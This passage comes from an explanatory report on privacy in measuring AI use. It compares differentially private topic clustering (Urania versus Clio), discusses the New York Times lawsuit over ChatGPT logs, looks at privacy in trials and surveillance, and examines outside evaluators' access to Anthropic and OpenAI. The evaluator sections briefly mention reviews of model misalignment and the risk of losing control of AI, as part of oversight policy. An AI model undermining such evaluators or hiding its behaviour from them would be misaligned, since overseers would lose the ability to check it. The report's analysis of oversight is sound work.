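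The threshold also rises if each person can contribute to several topics. A method that takes five keywords from each conversation has to divide both ε and δ among them, so a keyword needs to appear in nearly 100 conversations.

### How Urania compares with Clio

Urania follows the same broad plan as Clio but adds noise wherever a single conversation could affect the result. A private clustering method chooses each cluster's centre so that no one conversation can move it much. Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that then appear too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation, usually from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model then describes each cluster from its most common keywords.

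The model that writes the descriptions never sees a conversation or a summary of one. Its descriptions are therefore as private as the keywords, even if it doesn't try to leave out names, because processing a differentially private result can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the simplified version's topics as the correct answers and measured what share of them Urania also found. The total ε in the table is the sum of the ε values for each time Urania adds noise.

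| Urania's privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found | Urania's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 91% | – |
| Very low | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 8% | 64% |

The loss is severe, with the number of clusters falling from about 3,700 at the lowest privacy setting to about 300 at the highest. Even the highest setting has a total ε of 5, at which the employer's estimate in the earlier example could rise from 1% to 60%. Liu and colleagues attribute the lost clusters mainly to the private clustering method, which places some centres so badly that no conversations are assigned to them. A better method might recover some of the missing topics.

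The judges in the last column, which seems to favour Urania, were language models. When a model scored the two kinds of summary separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Some of Urania's summaries were wrong. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio summarized the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania summarized it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". I give more weight to the missing topics than to the judges' preferences.

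Liu and colleagues also tested how easily someone could tell from the summaries whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, present this as evidence of much stronger protection. But with only 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The test also used ε = 21, at which the formal guarantee would allow a result to become about 1.3 billion times as likely. The case for Urania therefore depends on its formal guarantee, which is much stronger when ε is small.

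A provider that wants to measure how AI use is spreading could choose most of its categories in advance and publish a noisy count for each. It could also run a tool like Clio internally to find new topics, then add them to the public list. Adding a topic can itself reveal something about the people who discussed it, so the provider would need to wait until enough people had discussed a topic before adding it.

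### Repeated releases and frequent users

The guarantee weakens every time a provider publishes another result from the same conversations. If it published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results to cut the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14, making the exact count obvious.

In the simplest accounting, the epsilons of successive releases add up. Twelve releases at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 12, which allows a result to become about 163,000 times as likely. More careful accounting can give a lower total for many small releases, but the total still grows. To keep the total at 1 under simple accounting, the provider has to limit each release to ε = 1/12. The noise in a simple count then has a standard deviation of about 17, which is harmless for a count of 10,000, but the threshold for a new topic rises to more than 200 people. Researchers who want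 to explore the data freely therefore use up the privacy allowance much faster than those who choose their questions in advance.

If each conversation has exactly one of 165 labels, it affects only one of the 165 counts, so publishing all 165 counts uses no more of the allowance than publishing one. Adding a second table that sorts the same conversations by country uses more.

Monthly counts of new conversations can also share an allowance, because each conversation appears in only one month, though the same person may appear in every month. This matters for Urania, which protects single conversations. Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on any single user's influence, but Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem.

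The difference is large for anyone who uses AI often. Suppose someone has 300 conversations about the same illness. If the guarantee for one conversation has an ε of 1, the ε for all 300 together could be as high as 300, which is effectively no protection. The published results could reveal that such a person is in the data even if no single conversation has much effect on them. Clio's minimums are better here because they count accounts as well as conversations, though a person can have several accounts.

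A provider can protect each person's whole record by limiting how much each person contributes to a count and adding random noise to the total. If the provider lets each person add up to 300 conversations, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 424. If it counts each person once, the noise needs a standard deviation of only 1.4. Counting each person once leaves out how often people use AI, but it is the better measure for some purposes, such as telling a government how many people AI has helped to reach a dangerous level of skill.

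### Stored conversations are a separate problem

Differential privacy protects people from being exposed by what a provider publishes, but it doesn't protect the conversations stored on the provider's servers, which thieves can steal, staff can search and courts can demand. Liu and colleagues say that Urania doesn't address the risks of collecting so much data in one place.

Anthropic deliberately uses Clio with less privacy when it looks for abuse. It removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules or revealed the pattern, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic needed identifiable records to do this.

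### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the system used their work, though the users in those conversations had no part in the lawsuit.

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which gives one party's view, the newspaper's first demand, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion conversations. The Decoder (2025) reports that the Times originally sought 120 million logs and OpenAI offered 20 million, so the 1.4 billion and 120 million figures may refer to different stages of the dispute. For a time, OpenAI also had to keep conversations that users had deleted.

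OpenAI then resisted handing over even the 20 million conversations. It argued that 99.99% of them were irrelevant and proposed to search for the relevant ones itself. By that figure, it would have handed over about 2,000. But the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, much as outside researchers have to trust a provider's labels when they can't read the conversations.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that when OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she replied that it hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk. She noted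 that OpenAI was removing identifying details and that a court order limited how the other side could use the data. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, including her rejection of the search proposal. OpenAI complied with the order.

These protections help, but they resemble Clio's more than Urania's. If ChatGPT conversations contain identifying information as often as Claude's did, about 2 million of the 20 million contained some before OpenAI masked them. If the masking failed for 1% of those, 20,000 would still be identifiable. Differential privacy couldn't have replaced the masking, because lawyers trying to show that ChatGPT copied an article need the exact words ChatGPT produced.

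In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They also accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). As of 2 November, the court had still not decided the central question of the case, whether copyright law allows companies to train AI on copyrighted material (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

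One way to protect the people in usage records is to keep less data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it. A provider could label conversations soon after they happen, store only the counts for each label and delete the text. But deletion has to be routine and start before a lawsuit, since a company that deletes relevant records during one may be destroying evidence.

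Deletion also limits research. OpenAI could recalculate its Signals statistics back to July 2024 with a larger sample because it still had messages from that time. If it had kept only the original counts, nobody could correct an old classifier's mistakes or look for a skill that seemed unimportant two years ago. A reasonable compromise for measuring slow changes might be to keep a small random sample for longer and delete the rest. A breach or a court order could still expose that sample, but it would affect far fewer people.

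### Does monitoring change what people ask?

If people know that a company analyses their conversations, or that a court might see them, they may avoid sensitive questions. Usage records would then understate those uses. Suppose 2% of conversations are about a worrying symptom, and a quarter of the people who would have started one decide not to after hearing about a court order. The share falls to about 1.5%, and a researcher might conclude that people need less medical help from AI. The effect could be larger for misuse, because people who misuse AI have the most reason to stop asking or to switch to a model they can run privately.

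There is very little evidence on whether this happens with AI assistants. Tamkin and colleagues name the loss of users' trust as a risk of Clio but don't measure it, and no published study appears to have done so. Growth in the number of ChatGPT users during the court dispute doesn't settle the question, since people can use an assistant more and still stop telling it certain things.

OpenAI could use its own records to test whether the November 2025 order changed the share of questions that were sensitive. The order covered consumer accounts but not business ones, so a difference-in-differences study could compare the change in each group. The comparison would be imperfect, because people ask about different things at work and the news may have alarmed some business users just as much.

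An experiment would be more convincing. A provider could randomly offer some users immediate deletion of their conversations, count the topics just before deleting the text, and compare the counts with those for users who didn't get the offer. More medical or legal questions in the first group would suggest that people normally hold such questions back. But the people who distrust the provider most might not believe the offer, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much they hold back.

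## What do trials and public surveillance cost in privacy, and who should see the data?

Trials cover far fewer people than usage records do, but they collect much more detail about each person. In METR's first developer trial, researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how people worked with and without AI. Developers agree to be recorded, but a recording can capture anything on their screens, including a colleague's message or a customer's address, without those people's consent.

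In Active Site's trial, the novices' notebooks, their conversations with AI models and the staff's assessments of their samples show what each person tried and how far they got. In dual-use biology, unlike most skills, a good score may be more sensitive than a bad one. Nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks, and a list of their names could cause them trouble with an employer or a security agency, even though they did nothing wrong.

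People in the comparison group also give up some privacy, without getting AI in return. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that researchers could monitor these participants for AI use and remove anyone who broke the rules. Blocking AI websites on a borrowed laptop is less intrusive because the software doesn't need to log everything else the person does, but it can't stop them from using AI on their own phone.

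### What consent covers

U.S. federal rules require researchers to tell participants about foreseeable risks and how far their records will stay confidential. If researchers might remove names and reuse the data in later studies without asking again, they have to say so in the consent form. Such reuse can be valuable. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues discovered the planning mistakes in Active Site's DNA task only by going back to the notebooks and conversations. The federal rules apply to research the government conducts or supports, so a company that pays for its own trial may not have to follow them.

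Removing names may also not be enough to hide people's identities in a small field. Paskov and colleagues identify their 16 interviewees only by a letter and a type of organisation, but just one worked for an AI company and one for a government. They had approached 53 people, and one interviewee said the AI uplift world is "still kind of small". A well-connected reader could probably make a good guess at who some of them are. The Los Alamos pilot, with five employees in each group, would have the same problem if colleagues knew who had taken part.

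### Why other researchers may not see the results

Some of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were never meant for publication, and published ones often leave out important details. One interviewee complained that the reports AI companies release with their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. A success rate is almost impossible to interpret without that information.

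Security is a good reason to withhold some of the data. A record of where each novice got stuck in a dangerous procedure, and which advice helped, could be useful to an attacker. It is much harder to see how the number of participants or the time limit would be. Commercial secrecy is a separate reason, and a company can use it to hide a result that is merely unwelcome.

Before signing a contract, researchers can insist on the right to publish, as another interviewee suggested. Paskov and colleagues point out that this depends on how much each side needs the other. A team that relies on a company for access to its model has little leverage. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the design and overall results and let approved researchers study the rest in a secure facility. Paskov and colleagues propose similar tiered access to fixed versions of AI models.

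### Monitoring people who never signed up

People who use a sewer system can't opt out of wastewater monitoring. The World Health Organization's 2017 guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance allow some monitoring without individual consent if it needs complete data and people are properly protected.

How much privacy protection people need when their sewage is tested depends largely on how many of them share a pipe. CASPER's sites cover about 480,000 people each on average, so finding a virus at one site reveals almost nothing about any individual. In August 2020, however, the University of Arizona found the COVID-19 virus in sewage from a single dormitory. It tested all 311 people who lived or worked there and found two who were infected. Acting so early may well have prevented an outbreak, but the case also shows how quickly a sewage sample and a list of residents can be used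 to find particular people. Residents might have objected if the university had been looking for illegal drugs.

Metagenomic sequencing adds another risk because it can pick up human DNA. Laboratories can delete the human sequences before sharing the data. They can also report results only for large areas, although that would have ruled out the neighbourhood sampling that investigators used in the Wisconsin measles case.

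DNA-order screening affects fewer people but produces more detailed records about them. US government guidance first issued in 2010 recommends that providers keep customers' orders for at least eight years. An order can reveal what a laboratory is working on before it has published or patented anything. Baum and colleagues expect 50 legitimate requests a day worldwide for controlled sequences. At that rate, eight years of records would contain nearly 150,000 such orders, almost all for lawful research. SecureDNA encrypts the sequences so that its servers can check an order without exposing its contents to SecureDNA, but the company that makes the DNA still has to know the sequence.

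Health records pose a different problem, because the police may later want them for another purpose. Singapore's government had assured people that it would use data from TraceTogether, its COVID-19 programme, only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it acknowledged that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law restricting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

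The WHO guidelines advise against giving identifiable surveillance data to agencies that are likely to act against individuals. This is awkward for poison centres, because police need to know about a cluster of deliberate poisonings. A centre could report the cluster and its location, and leave police to ask a court for names. Clear limits on what police receive would also protect the statistics, because some people will stop calling if they think the police are listening, and a fall in calls could look like a fall in poisonings.

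### How public text can cast suspicion on groups

Counting marker words in published papers reveals little that was private, because the authors chose to publish the text. It also can't identify which of them used AI. But it can make whole groups look suspect. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 AI helped write 72% of papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, compared with 37% from seven countries they class as mainly English-speaking. Estimates for individual countries ranged from 28% for the United Kingdom to 85% for South Korea.

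The estimates count any detectable AI help, including corrections to the author's English, so they don't show that a Korean paper is less trustworthy than a British one. Surveyed researchers often report using AI to translate drafts, and Holzwarth and colleagues consider this one of its main benefits. The study also classified papers by the location of the first author's institution, so a Korean researcher at a London university counts as British.

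The figures are even less useful for judging individual papers. An editor who suspected every paper from the mainly non-English-speaking countries and none from the seven English-speaking ones would be wrong about 28% of the first group and 37% of the second. Looking for the marker words wouldn't help much either, because by 2025 they were almost equally common in both groups. Before 2023 they were much rarer in papers from non-English-speaking countries, so the gap between 72% and 37% comes from how much each group's writing has changed, which nobody can see in a single paper.

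Software that claims to detect AI in individual texts has already harmed some of the same people. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of these essays as AI-written, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may do better, but a country-level estimate gives a suspicious examiner another reason to believe a false alarm. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing country estimates only when necessary and stating each time that AI use isn't misconduct.

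### Leaving the data with providers

The best argument for leaving usage records with AI providers is that they already have them, and every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal people's conversations. Providers also have the staff and computing power to analyse the records and suspend accounts that cause harm.

The main argument against leaving the data with providers is that they decide what everyone else learns. A company that sells AI has an interest in showing large benefits and small harms, and it can choose its categories and when it publishes to suit that interest. Even an honest provider can't measure the total, because it can't see its competitors' users.

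### Giving governments access

Governments could require every large provider to count the same things in the same way. They could also link those counts to health, tax or crime records, which no company could do alone.

A UK parliamentary committee and Anthropic disagree over access to METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic declined to give the committee the unredacted version because publishing the missing material could help other AI developers. The committee's chair, Byrne, asked for it again on 4 December 2026, this time in confidence, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutiny.

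That seems right for trade secrets, as long as the committee can keep them secret. The argument is much weaker for handing over users' conversations. A government can arrest people or refuse them a visa because of what they typed, and Singapore's experience shows that a government can change its promise about how it will use data after people have supplied it.

### Giving independent evaluators access

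Evaluators can't arrest anyone and don't sell competing models. If several companies gave the same evaluator access, it could also compare them using one set of definitions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

But evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

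The evaluator's funding is another concern. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). With that much at stake, Accenture has an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic.

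Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that held millions of private conversations would be a far more attractive target.

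### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks to competitors, and one idea under discussion was for their employees to watch the evaluators work. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the secrets companies most want to protect can also be the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

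Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

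How much a company may redact is a poor guide to how much the public sees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. In the November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, the company could redact only non-public information, yet the redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. The earlier review was fairly light and based on a single internal report, while the later one drew on much more material that competitors would want.

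On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their terms in some detail.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

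Transluce's pilot is shorter, at six weeks from early December, and unpaid. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and can decline requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

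Transluce says this isn't employee-like access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR, objecting that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

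The right to disclose what is missing is the most useful of these terms because it lets readers judge how far to trust a conclusion, although they still can't check it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, since there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The same is true of diffuse uplift. If two evaluators reached different totals from secret data, outsiders couldn't find out why.

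OpenAI's four assessments mostly concern how its models behave during training and internal use, and none is designed to measure what ordinary users gain from AI. The redaction terms protect the company's secrets, so an evaluator studying usage records would need separate rules to protect users.

It is probably best to divide the work of analysing usage records between the provider and the evaluators. Conversations would stay on the provider's servers. Evaluators would choose the questions, test the classifier on a random sample at the provider's offices, and publish the counts and their method. A parliamentary committee or regulator could see the unredacted report in confidence, but not individual conversations. Police would still need a court order for those. Companies could still refuse to take part, or withdraw when the results became uncomfortable, unless a law required them to participate.

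### The methods compared

The protection that people need also depends on how researchers collect the data and whether the people in them had any choice.

| Method | People observed | Did they agree? | What could leak | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Participants, and others who appear in recordings | Participants only | Screen contents, AI conversations, skill scores | Consent, and restricted access to raw data |
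| Surveys | Respondents | Yes | Answers about work and pay | Storing names separately |
| Workplace rollouts | Employees | Often only the employer did | Each person's output and AI use | Publishing group averages only |
| Usage records | One provider's users | Usually only by accepting its terms | Illnesses, debts, business plans | Minimum group sizes or differential privacy |
| Misuse investigations | Suspects and victims | No | Identities, mistaken suspicions | Access for a few authorised staff |
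| Marker words in papers | Authors | To publication, but not to this use | Little about individuals, but suspicion of groups | No judgements about single papers |
| AI marks in code | Programmers | To publication, but not to this use | Which people used AI | Publishing totals only |
| Official statistics | Workers, businesses, crime victims | Often no choice | Details of very small groups | Withholding small counts |
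| Poison-centre calls | Callers and patients | To getting advice, rarely to monitoring | Health details | Limits on police access |
| DNA-order screening | Customers | As a condition of ordering | Unpublished research | Encrypted screening |
| Wastewater | Everyone connected to the sewer | No | Infections in a small building or area | Sampling large populations |
| Evaluations inside AI companies | Company staff | The company did; staff may have less choice | Trade secrets, private remarks | On-site work and redaction |
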